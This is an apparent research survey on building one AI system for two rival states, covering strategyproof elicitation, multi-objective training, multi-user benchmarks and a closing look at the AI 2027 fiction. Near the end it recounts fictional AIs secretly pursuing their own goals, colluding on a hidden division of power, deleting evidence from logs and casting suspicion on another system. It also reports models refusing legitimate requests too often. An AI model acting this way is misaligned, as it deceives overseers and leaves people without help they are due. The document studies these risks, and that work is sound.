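The system could ignore what the states say and watch what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) analysed this approach. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps a person whose goal only that person knows. In the multi-principal version, each principal knows its own reward function. The robot knows none of them, but it knows how the world works and has a rule for combining rewards, such as adding them up.

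The principals act first, and each earns rewards from its own actions. The robot watches and applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Then the robot acts to maximize the combined rewards it has inferred. Each principal's utility is

α × (value of its own demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (value of the robot's actions)

where α is the weight the principal puts on the first phase. With a single principal, both players want the robot to learn the truth. With two, each would like the robot to learn something slightly false.

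One common method makes the system's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations, which is easy to exploit. Suppose A wants the system to spend 60% of its time on border security, and B's demonstration spends 20%. A can demonstrate 100%, which brings the average to 60%. Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two simulated people, and found that the second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first had a similar goal, and misleadingly when the first had a quite different one. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of working it out does not protect the system.

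A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that a cleverer learning method won't fix this. If the demonstrations matter little in themselves and preferences can take any form, only two kinds of deterministic procedure give every principal a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Either one principal dictates the result, or only two results are possible. Gibbard later extended the theorem to procedures that use chance, where random mixtures of these two kinds also qualify. For example, A and B could draw lots and let the winner choose the system's goal. Neither would have a reason to lie, but in the two-issue example each would expect 5 instead of 8.

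### Making false signals expensive

Gibbard's theorem stops being an obstacle when α is large, because a principal then loses something by giving a misleading demonstration. Suppose A has to spend a year working on one issue by itself before the deal, and the system infers A's priorities from its choice. If A works on issue 2 to create a false impression, it gives up 6 during that year and gains 0.67 in the deal. The lie leaves A worse off once the year matters more than about a ninth as much as the deal.

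Ruling out every lie under every procedure takes much more. In the follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues prove that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is always best when a principal cares more than M times as much about its own demonstration as about the robot's actions. Putting less weight on the demonstration still helps. In a vote among three people over three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to vote strategically. The fraction falls to a ninth when a voter cares as much about the reward from the vote itself as about the outcome.

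The follow-up's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. The paper suggests that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for them.

Principals who act honestly can still reveal too little about their preferences. Suppose one principal values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither principal would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose sharing control during the learning phase. The principals take turns choosing an action, and the robot carries out each choice only the first time that principal makes it. A principal who wants further rewards has to move on to its second choice and then its third, which reveals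 its whole ranking.

### Deals that private information can block

Even apart from Gibbard's theorem, private information can stop two states from reaching a deal that would benefit both. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. Suppose A offers to pay B to close its AI programme and join a common one. The deal is worth *v* to A and costs B *c*, so it should go ahead whenever *v* exceeds *c*.

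Suppose A's value *v* is 0.6 and B's cost *c* is 0.4. A will report honestly only if its price doesn't rise with its own report, so A should pay the lowest value at which the deal would still go ahead, which is 0.4. By the same reasoning, B should receive the highest cost at which the deal would still go ahead, which is 0.6. An outsider has to supply the missing 0.2. By the theorem, some worthwhile deals will fail under any scheme in which both sides can refuse to take part and no outsider adds money.

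When each side thinks the other's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible scheme completes the deal only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 0.25. Nearly half of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the states lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

The theorem applies to a joint system only if the states are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile at all. Suppose everyone knows that A expects between 0.40 and 0.50 from racing and B expects between 0.25 and 0.35. A fixed split of 0.58 and 0.42 then satisfies both, and neither has to report its exact number. If A might expect as much as 0.7 and B as much as 0.5, no fixed split is sure to satisfy both, and the theorem applies. A race that both sides know to be very dangerous is easier to settle because the danger lowers what each expects from racing.

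The theorem also doesn't apply if the states commit to a deal before either learns how strong its programme will be. Each then compares the deal with its average prospects without one, and payments between the two can make honesty worthwhile without outside money. But a state that later learns its programme is well ahead will regret signing.

### Honesty without payments

If the states can't pay each other, they can use a simpler procedure that gives them less to lie about. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, worked out every strategyproof way to divide a set of indivisible items between two players when all the items must go to someone. In all of these procedures, the players choose from bundles fixed in advance and may swap certain bundles if both want to.

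A simple swap works in the two-issue example. Each state gets control of one issue, and the two can trade. They both accept the swap if A starts with issue 2 and B with issue 1, and both refuse it if they start the other way round. Each state ends up with 8 in either case. Neither can gain by lying, because each only has to answer yes or no.

The swap works less well if both states care more about the same issue. Suppose B values issue 1 at 6 and issue 2 at 4, and starts with issue 1. B will refuse to trade, so A gets 2 and B gets 6. The opposite assignment would give A 8 and B 4. The states also have to agree on which issue each starts with, which is a smaller version of the original bargain.

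Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, propose a method that discards part of each side's share instead of charging a fine. It finds the division with the largest product of utilities, then reduces each side's share in proportion to the harm its presence does to the other. In the two-issue example, B would get 10 if A were absent but gets 8 with A present, so A keeps 80% of issue 1. Both states get 6.4. The method guarantees each participant at least 37% of its value in the original division, and no strategyproof method can guarantee more than half. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a version for two participants that always achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible total.

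Rival states would find it hard to commit credibly to wasting capacity. After both governments have reported, a fifth of the joint system's capacity is idle, and both would like to use it. If they expect to make a second deal over the idle capacity, they no longer have the same reason to report honestly for the first.

Another approach ignores how strongly each side feels. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a mediator asks each party only which direction it wants to move the current proposal, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating how strong its preference is. The paper proves that such a mediator cannot always find the Nash solution, which depends on the strength of preferences.

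### Training language models on strategic reports

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind of answer these people prefer. Often a *reward model* scores the answers in their place. If two states supply the comparisons or the reward models, either state can use them to lie about its preferences.

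In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a company that trains one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the company maximizes the weighted total of the rewards, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for example by giving its least favourite answers even lower scores.

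Their remedy is to charge each group for the loss its participation causes the others. In the two-issue example, A's participation causes B a loss of 2, so A pays 2 and keeps a net 6. If A reported 40 and 10 instead, it would win both issues, worth 10, but would owe the full 10 that B lost, leaving it with nothing. A group can never gain by misreporting, whatever the other side does.

The guarantee requires extra training, because the company has to work out what model it would have built without each group. For two states, that means two more training runs. The company can save money by stopping these runs early or by using saved versions of the main model, but then it loses either the assurance that payments are never negative or the strict guarantee of honesty. The method also needs an objective that is a sum, so it doesn't work for the Nash product. Finally, the payments have to go to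 someone outside the pair, because if A's payment went to B, B could raise it by exaggerating its own loss.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small, older language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones; in another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. A group could profit by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences with the other group, but with the payments, honesty was best in every case. The tests checked that the formula works in practice, but they covered only these two lies, chose among ready-made blends of models, and did not search for the best possible lie.

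In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get truthful reports without payments. In their example of what can go wrong, one answer is worth 0.5 to each of two people, and another is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A system that maximizes the total should choose the first answer. But if the first person pretends to dislike whatever the second person likes, their preferences cancel out and the system chooses the second answer.

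They prove that with *k* people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total, or half for two states. To do better in less extreme cases, they propose estimating each person's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature of an answer. The method allows cautiously for estimation errors and assumes that the system can vary each feature independently. The possible gain from lying then shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons.

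The median is much less useful for two rivals than for a crowd. An exaggerated report barely moves the median of a thousand numbers, but the median of two numbers is their average, which either side can shift by exaggerating. The proven bound on lost welfare has one part that shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons and another that shrinks only as the number of people grows, so two states can't remove the second part by supplying more data. The states could add a third number, fixed in advance, and take the median of all three. But if they want opposite things, the fixed number will usually lie between their reports and become the result.

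*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) presents a larger family of strategyproof methods for people whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. In one, the system holds a separate vote on each question it might face, counting only which answer each person prefers. In another, it answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. The paper shows how to build this lottery into a single model, exactly or as closely as one likes, so that the model's varied answers give everyone the same average welfare as the lottery. Rivals would find many small draws easier to accept than one draw that decides everything.

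These methods lose a great deal when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited in four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. A and B would do worse than those results might suggest, because they disagree on both issues. Their votes would cancel, and each would get 5 instead of 8. Ordinary RLHF has similar effects when everyone's choices are perfectly consistent. When choices are noisy, a person with a mild preference can gain influence by pretending to have a strong one.

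Current AI assistants rarely try to elicit weights. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to set each user's priority when they tested models that served several users. They warn that a model without such a rule may favour whoever words a request most assertively, which would reward exaggeration in a cruder way.

### When the principals are states

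Payments are in theory the most effective way to get truthful reports, but they work least well between great powers because no court can make a powerful state pay. Each state could deposit assets with a neutral country beforehand, but the deposit would have to equal a substantial part of the AI system's value. Swaps, lotteries and fixed splits require no fines or evidence. A fixed split is best when both sides clearly prefer it to racing, and swaps can then recover some of the gains that are possible because the sides have different priorities.

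Where the states do have to report, the right check depends on the kind of information. Forecasts are the easiest to check, since events eventually prove them right or wrong. The method in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives more weight over time to people whose reports prove accurate. Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty worthwhile without payments, even for forecasters who would otherwise exaggerate to gain influence. But the method relies on a trusted source of facts, such as road sensors that later confirm a traffic report, so it could test A's prediction about an inspection but not A's statement that its border matters four times as much as its trade.

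When nobody can check the answer, *peer prediction* pays people based on how their reports relate to other people's, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. This method also relies on payments, and A's statements about its own priorities may tell the system very little about B's priorities.

A state's fallback depends partly on facts that inspectors could check, such as its chips, its engineers and the quality of its models. Each state wants to appear strong, so the builders could credit it only with the strength it proves. A state that hid evidence would then hurt itself. In the linear example, if inspectors could establish each fallback to within 0.05, a lie about one of them would move the split by at most 0.025. But some states can't prove their strength without giving away the secrets behind it, and might prefer to race. The rule gives states another reason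 to arm before the talks.

An AI inspector could reduce this problem. It could examine both programmes in a sealed facility, report only the two fallbacks or the resulting split, and then be erased, whereas human inspectors would remember what they saw. The states would still have to trust the inspector and make sure that it saw everything relevant. The second may be harder, because a government can hide a data centre.

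Letting AI advisers report on the states' behalf is less promising. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models whose interests differed from those of the person they advised. Without a hint, the models added a constant bias to the true number, which a listener who knew the bias could subtract. The stronger models could work out a vaguer strategy when given a hint, but they usually did worse when they used it, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if vagueness helped them. A government could also train its adviser to mislead.

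Stakes are the hardest to verify, because no inspection can directly measure how much a government cares about something. Its past behaviour is the best evidence. If A has spent four times as much on its border as on trade for twenty years, it probably wasn't trying to influence a deal that nobody had yet thought of. Budgets are imperfect evidence, since a cheap goal can matter more than an expensive one, and some spending is secret. Governments that know the builders will study their budgets can also start spending for show. A few misleading programmes would cost far less than a decisive AI system is worth, so the builders should rely mainly on behaviour from before anyone expected the talks.

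## Training and testing one model for several principals

After the two states have agreed on goals and weights, the builders have to train a model to act on them. The most direct method is to score every answer with one reward model for A and another for B, and train on the weighted sum. With weights of 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, an answer that scores 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B gets about 0.58. An answer that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.6, so training makes the second answer more likely.

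Developers more often pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, which can hide the compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of the people rate options X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half rate them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every option wins half of its comparisons in the pooled data, so the reward model doesn't distinguish Y, the compromise, from X and Z, and chance decides the result. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar case with three groups that each have their own favourite. A model trained on the pooled reward always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch to another.

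Zhong and colleagues record which party made each comparison, estimate a separate reward for each party, and then combine the rewards. In their example, adding the rewards still leaves every option tied at 1. Multiplying them favours Y, which scores 0.25 while the others score 0. However, a coin toss between X and Z would also give each party 0.5 on average, so the product singles out Y only if the choice is between single answers. The method allows for limited data by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable rewards consistent with the comparisons. Its guarantees assume honest feedback, and somebody else has to set the parties' weights.

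### What a weighted reward can miss

Without lotteries, a weighted sum can miss compromises where the frontier bends inward, as in the earlier choice between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Lotteries may be unavailable because the system always takes the action with the highest score, or because the principals reject them. For example, if the three options are sites for a power station in state A, in state B and on their border, the two states might refuse to let a coin decide where the joint system builds it.

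*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends *Tchebycheff scalarization* instead. This rule measures how far each side falls short of its best possible result, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option that makes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls as small as possible. The border site leaves both states 6 short, while either of the other sites leaves one state 10 short, so the rule picks the border site when the weights are equal. The builders can reach every part of the frontier by varying the weights.

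*GraphAllocBench* (2026) tests models that take the weights on the principals' goals as an input, so that one model can serve many bargains. Such a model would suit bet-settling, where the weights change after training ends. A smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule worked better than weighted sums on frontiers that bend inward, but it still had trouble when the frontier also had gaps. The trained models sometimes settled on a locally good policy and missed whole stretches of the frontier. They also did worse on goals that rarely produced a reward. A state whose main goal is to prevent a rare disaster could therefore get less from training than a rival whose goal produces rewards every day.

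### Training on the product of gains

The builders can also train directly on the Nash product. In the original example, the model would maximize

log(u_A − 0.48) + log(u_B − 0.32)

where u_A and u_B are the average utilities that its behaviour gives the two states. Each training step then gives A's utility a weight of 1/(u_A − 0.48) and B's a weight of 1/(u_B − 0.32). If the model currently gives A 0.62 of the capacity and B 0.38, the weights are about 7 and 17, so training shifts capacity toward B. It stops when A has 0.58 and B has 0.42. A weighted sum could not do this, because the frontier in that example is a straight line.

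But the formula is undefined while either state gets less than its fallback, which will probably happen early in training, so the builders would have to begin with another objective. They also need good estimates of u_A and u_B across everything the system will do, since the product applies to averages rather than to each answer.

Guaranteeing each state a minimum share causes a related problem. In an example from *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent has to reach a threshold on one objective and then do as well as it can on another. The agent learns the average value of each action and applies the threshold at every step. When its actions have random results, it settles on a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal. Guaranteeing a minimum therefore needs a training method that evaluates the whole policy.

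### Bargaining over each training step

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, apply Nash's rule inside the training process. Their method, Nash-MTL, is for models that learn several tasks at once. It uses each task's *gradient*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that task fastest. If we treat A's goal and B's goal as the tasks, each step works as follows:

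1. Compute the gradients g_A and g_B.
2. Treat every small change Δ to the parameters as a possible deal. It is worth g_A · Δ to A and g_B · Δ to B, which is roughly how much it improves each goal. If there is no deal, the parameters stay as they are and both sides gain 0.
3. Among changes of a fixed size, find the one with the largest product of gains. It points in the direction α_A g_A + α_B g_B, where α_A and α_B are positive numbers such that each side's α times its gain from moving in that direction equals 1.
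4. Make the change, compute new gradients and repeat.

*Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (Zhao, 2026) works through a case where A's gradient is g_A = (1, 0) and B's is g_B = (0, 2). Adding the gradients gives (1, 2), which moves the model mostly toward B's goal because B's numbers are larger. Nash-MTL weights the gradients by α_A = 1 and α_B = 1/2, so the model moves in the direction (1, 1). A state therefore gains nothing by multiplying its rewards by 10.

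*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) extends the method to parties with unequal bargaining power by raising each party's gain to an exponent that reflects its power before multiplying. Gains rise less than proportionally with bargaining power. For example, if the two gradients are equally long and at right angles, a party with four times the other's power gets only twice the gain.

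Nash-MTL did well against other methods in its original tests. In one test, a single model learned to predict several properties of molecules. When training weighted the properties equally, the model did 178% worse on average than separate models that each learned one property. Nash-MTL reduced this gap to 62%, and the next best method reduced it to 77%. But the joint model was still much worse than separate models, which the rivals would otherwise build.

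A more basic difficulty for A and B is that the fallback in Nash-MTL is the current model, whereas in the states' bargain it is the race. When the states divide a fixed capacity, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no change helps both sides and the method has no solution. If the model started by giving A 0.9 of the capacity, Nash-MTL would leave it there, even though B expects 0.32 from racing. Progress is also very slow when the gradients are almost opposed. At an angle of 170 degrees, the average of two equally long gradients is only about 9% as long as either. Nash-MTL can be used to find improvements that benefit both states, but not to carry out a bargain over what remains.

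### Goals that interfere with each other

Training a model toward one goal can make it worse at another, even when the goals are compatible in principle. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small language models to give accurate, clear and concise answers to mathematics problems. They compared nine ways of combining the three rewards, including fixed weights, a Tchebycheff rule and Nash-MTL. In 19 of 30 runs they found interference, which they defined as one objective falling well below its peak while another improved. The objective that fell was always accuracy.

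Much of the loss came from training on the goals together. One model ended with an accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when trained on all three goals with fixed weights. In other tests, summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4 and covered much less of the original text.

Lu and Jiang trace part of the problem to the answers the model happens to produce. A small training step improves a goal if answers with a high combined score also tend to score well on that goal. Suppose the model mostly gives two kinds of answer. Long, correct ones score 1 for accuracy and 0.2 each for clarity and conciseness. Short, wrong ones score 0 for accuracy and 0.8 each for the other two. The wrong answers have the higher total, 1.6 against 1.4, so training makes them more common, even if short, correct answers would score highest. If A's goal is hard to learn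 and B's is easy, a model trained with equal weight on both could drift toward B's in the same way.

The choice of model mattered as much as the method. Of the 19 cases of interference, 18 occurred in two models from the Qwen2.5 family. In the newer Qwen3 model of similar size, only fixed weights caused interference. The two states therefore couldn't tell from the formula alone whether training would benefit both. They would have to measure performance on each goal throughout training.

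Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises a goal's weight when training starts to neglect it. In one set of runs, it increased final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but accuracy then had 74% of the total weight. Engineers who want a model that does everything reasonably well can accept that, but rivals who have agreed on the weights may see the change as a breach of their deal. The states could avoid this dispute by agreeing on the result instead, such as shares of 0.58 and 0.42, and letting the engineers adjust the training weights until the model produces it.

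### Retraining on what each side selects

Developers increasingly train models on text and images that earlier models produced. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when two groups with different tastes select this material. In each round, the model produces a set of candidates. With probability *q*, group 1 picks one, and otherwise group 2 does. Each group is more likely to pick candidates it rates highly, and the model then retrains on the selections.

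With one group, the model ends up producing little except that group's favourites, but with two, under certain conditions, it ends up producing a mixture of both groups' favourites. If neither group much likes what the other prefers, group 1's favourites make up a share close to *q*. If their tastes overlap somewhat, the share can differ more from *q*. For example, if *q* is 0.6 and each group's selections boost the other's favourites at most a tenth as much as its own, the share ends up between about 0.56 and 0.67.

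The mixture is also a weighted Nash solution if each group's fallback is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. If group 1's favourites make up a share *s*, its gain is proportional to *s* and group 2's gain is proportional to 1 − *s*. The weighted product *s*^q × (1 − *s*)^(1 − q) is largest when *s* equals *q*. The process therefore needs only an agreement on how often each side gets to choose, not explicit bargaining.

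This result is weaker than it sounds for two states, because the fallback is total defeat and the theorem compares only mixtures of the two sides' favourites. In the two-issue example, an even mixture gives each state 5, but a compromise would give both 8. Whether retraining reaches that compromise depends on the scale of the rewards, which would not affect a true Nash solution. In Falahati and colleagues' formula for large sets of candidates, the chance of selecting an answer grows exponentially with its reward. If both states rate their favourites at 10 and the compromise at 8, the compromise shrinks to about 27% of its previous share in a round that starts from an even mixture of favourites. If they divide all their numbers by 10, its share grows by about 20% and the compromise eventually takes over.

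In the experiments, the smaller group also fared worse than the theory suggests. An image generator was retrained on selections that favoured two kinds of picture. The images stayed varied when each preference governed half of the selections, but nearly all of them fell into one category when the split was 30% to 70%. The measure of variety was then 0.036, while an exact 30-70 mixture of two categories would have scored 0.61. A matching share of the selections may therefore not protect a state with a minority share.

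### Ranking the principals

Companies that serve several parties with one model mostly rank the parties instead of setting weights. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to *operators* (businesses that build products on Claude), and then to users. The order isn't absolute, since an operator can limit what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, sets out a similar chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, and then users' instructions.

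A ranking settles conflicts without anyone measuring utilities, and it suits a business whose customers have accepted its terms. But it gives the lower-ranked party only what the higher-ranked one doesn't care about. If A ranked first in the two-issue example, A would win both issues and B would get nothing. No ranking of the two states can produce the compromise in which each gets 8.

The states could instead rank themselves separately on each subject, with A first on issue 1 and B first on issue 2. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows an operator to give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its budget. Ranking by subject produces the full compromise in the two-issue example. It works less well when the subjects compete for the same resources, because somebody still has to decide how much capacity each subject gets.

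### Tests with several users

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test how well language models serve several people at once. The current version covers 26 models and three tasks. In the first task, users with different levels of authority send requests, and the model must decide which to accept and then carry those out. For example, a chief executive wants to halt a project, while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. In the second, the model guards confidential information from users who may pose as authorized staff. In the third, it schedules a meeting for several people and has to ask about their calendars.

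GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had the best average score, 90.5 out of 100. It also did best at scheduling but still failed to arrange a valid meeting in about a fifth of cases. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted.

| Model | Average score | Meetings arranged | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
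| GLM-5.3 | 90.5 | 80.1% | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 68.5% | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 68.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0 | 47.6% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.9 | 58.9% | 64% | 50% |

Follow-up tests on four older models help explain the failures. When a single organizer spoke for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of separate people. The losses from conflicting requests are harder to interpret, because removing the lower-ranked users' requests helped two models, made almost no difference to a third, and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate.

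Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy also fell by 6.7 points when job titles contradicted the stated order of authority, for instance when an intern was in charge of the task. The accuracy of the other three models hardly changed. A model that has learned assumptions about who usually matters could apply them to a deal between a large state and a small one.

Muses-Bench measures obedience to an order of authority set by someone else. It doesn't test whether a model can weigh two equal principals' goals at an agreed rate, so a model could score 100 without being able to divide capacity between A and B. Yang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

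### Enforcing the rules outside the model

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) takes much of the enforcement away from the language model by surrounding it with four pieces of software. A gatekeeper looks up what each user may see. A mediator turns the order of authority into a plan for each user. Separate workers then write the replies, so one user's messages never enter another's conversation. Finally, a checker searches each reply for restricted information and, if it finds any, replaces the reply with a refusal.

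On the Muses-Bench access tests, all four models that Fan and colleagues tried scored a perfect 1.000 for privacy. They also became more useful to authorized people. The share of legitimate requests that succeeded rose from 0.60 to 0.99 with a DeepSeek model, and accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 0.31 to 0.78 with a GPT model.

The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the checker blocks any reply that contains a listed secret and the test counts only such replies as leaks. A reply that gave away the same fact in different words would pass both.

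The design shows that fixed software can enforce a rule more reliably than a model's judgment if the rule is precise. Two states could use such a checker to enforce a minimum share of computing time. It would help much less in judging whether a research plan serves A and B in the right proportion. The checker also doesn't make a ranking any fairer. When instructions conflicted, average accuracy across all users stayed below 0.18 for every model, because the system had to refuse most lower-ranked requests.

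### Loyalty to one side

A joint system would talk to both states and hold each one's secrets. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) is the closest test of this, but its agents serve only one principal while talking to someone with opposing interests. For example, an agent sells a car for an owner who wants $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals the lower figure, gives in to pressure or hints that the owner is in a hurry. It also fails if it refuses the owner's own reasonable requests, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

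Li and Shi wrote 75 scenarios and compared 13 models on a core set of 36. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases, one failed more often than that but in less than half, and three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing too much. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty helped some models, cutting Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%. But GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76%, apparently because a warning about hostile strangers made an already cautious model refuse even more. Further training also left a trade-off between keeping secrets and accepting legitimate requests, and no version was among the best at both.

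These failures might be worse in a joint system. The loyalty prompt instructs the agent to treat the other party as a stranger and give its claims no weight, but when a system serves both A and B, the other party is also a principal. The system has to keep A's secrets from B and resist B's pressure for more than its share, while still working hard for B. Simple labels may help with part of this. When Li and Shi marked each message to show whether the agent was addressing its principal or an outsider, wrongful refusals in a small set of difficult cases fell from 9 in 12 to 3 in 12. A joint system would also need to track which principal may see which facts.

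### A proper test for rivals

None of these experiments trained a model on a bargain between two parties and then measured whether each got what it was due. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a test that builders could adapt, although it is meant for agents that negotiate with each other. Two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. The first agent values the goods at 2 and 1 per unit, and the second at 1 and 2. The best total value is 400, which they reach when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300. Because the experimenters know the true values, they can calculate exactly how far a deal falls short of the best total.

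A test of a joint system has to report what each principal gets and compare it with that principal's fallback. The total isn't enough, because giving everything to the first agent yields 300, the same as an even split. The test should also include the results of separate models trained for each side, since Lu and Jiang's experiment shows how much one goal can lose in joint training.

Some of the tasks need a smooth frontier. When each side gets its main issue, a wide range of weights leads to the same behaviour, so a model with the wrong weights would pass. If a share *s* is worth √*s* to each state, a weight of 0.54 on A's interests should give A 0.58 of the capacity, while 0.60 would give it 0.69, so such a task would reveal a small error in the weights. The testers should also change the units, the wording and the names of the two sides, none of which should affect the split.

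High stakes are the hardest part to reproduce. Most of the principals in these tests were simulated, and the opponents in Li and Shi's scenarios were language models, which may miss tactics that a determined human would try. Each state should hire its own experts to spend weeks trying to pull the system toward its side with forged orders, flattery and misleading evidence. A system that behaves well in a test might still not do so when it has real power, because training may not have instilled the intended goal.

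The results should show which side the errors favour as well as how common they are. Random errors that hurt both states equally would waste some of the gains but leave the terms of the bargain roughly unchanged, while errors that always favour A would change those terms. In the original example, B is due 0.42 and could get 0.32 by racing, so B would do better to race if the system diverted more than about 24% of B's share to A.

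## Building the system jointly and checking what it pursues

If A builds the joint system alone, B has to judge a finished product that A has had every chance to prepare for inspection. B would learn more by helping to build it. Dai and Tim Freeman proposed that AI systems could merge this way, by jointly building a successor that takes over their resources.

Two states could do the same. They would agree on the objective, build a new system from parts that both can inspect, transfer their chips and data centres to it, and close their own programmes. Starting afresh helps because B never saw the years of work behind A's existing models. The transfer makes the deal harder to break, since neither state keeps a rival system.

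Enforcing a bargain between AI systems built like today's would be harder than one LessWrong contributor thought. The contributor saw bargaining as the hard part and thought that AI systems could enforce the result fairly easily, for example by inspecting each other's source code. But a model's behaviour depends far more on its *parameters*, billions of numbers that training adjusts, than on the code that people write, and nobody can simply read a goal off those numbers.

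### Consensus-1

The most detailed accounts of a joint successor are fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, the race continues, and each country relies on a superintelligent AI system that has secretly developed its own goals. In 2029 the two systems propose to end an arms build-up by designing Consensus-1, a successor to both. Its official goal is for America and China to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' distorted values, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

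The story includes joint design and international monitoring, but the people involved cannot check the objective themselves. The bargain is real, but its principals are the AI systems rather than the two states.

In a note to the story, its publisher, the AI Futures Project, explains how such a replacement could work. The group thinks building a successor with an agreed goal is impossible today but would be easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence any goal at all. Replacing the old systems would still be tricky, so both sides would do it gradually and watch each other. If A broke the deal when the new system ran 30% of A's infrastructure, A would have to fight that 30% as well as everything B had.

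This protects B only if the new system is neutral. If it secretly served A, each stage of the replacement would give A control of another piece of B's infrastructure.

A second story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), uses Consensus-1 differently. Two AI systems with goals of their own, Agent-4 and Deep-2, threaten war against the United States, whose own system, Elara-3, is loyal. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of outer space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25% for the United States and its allies. They design Consensus-1 to enforce both this division, which they reveal only to a few American leaders, and a public arms control treaty. China's government signs the treaty without knowing about the division and later loses power.

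Even in the story, the three designers are not entirely confident that they have given Consensus-1 the right goal. The system also needs chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year, and for the first few months the signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

In the same story, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other, but the attempt fails. Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. States that used AI systems to inspect a joint system could face the same difficulty.

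Neither story is evidence of how likely any of this is. The second story's author tried two endings with a different Consensus-1 or none, found problems with both, and could not say whether the problems reflected the world or only a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo commented that the events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to Consensus-1 itself, calling it "the heat-death of Human Agency" because people would no longer be in charge.

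### Can the weaker side check the stronger?

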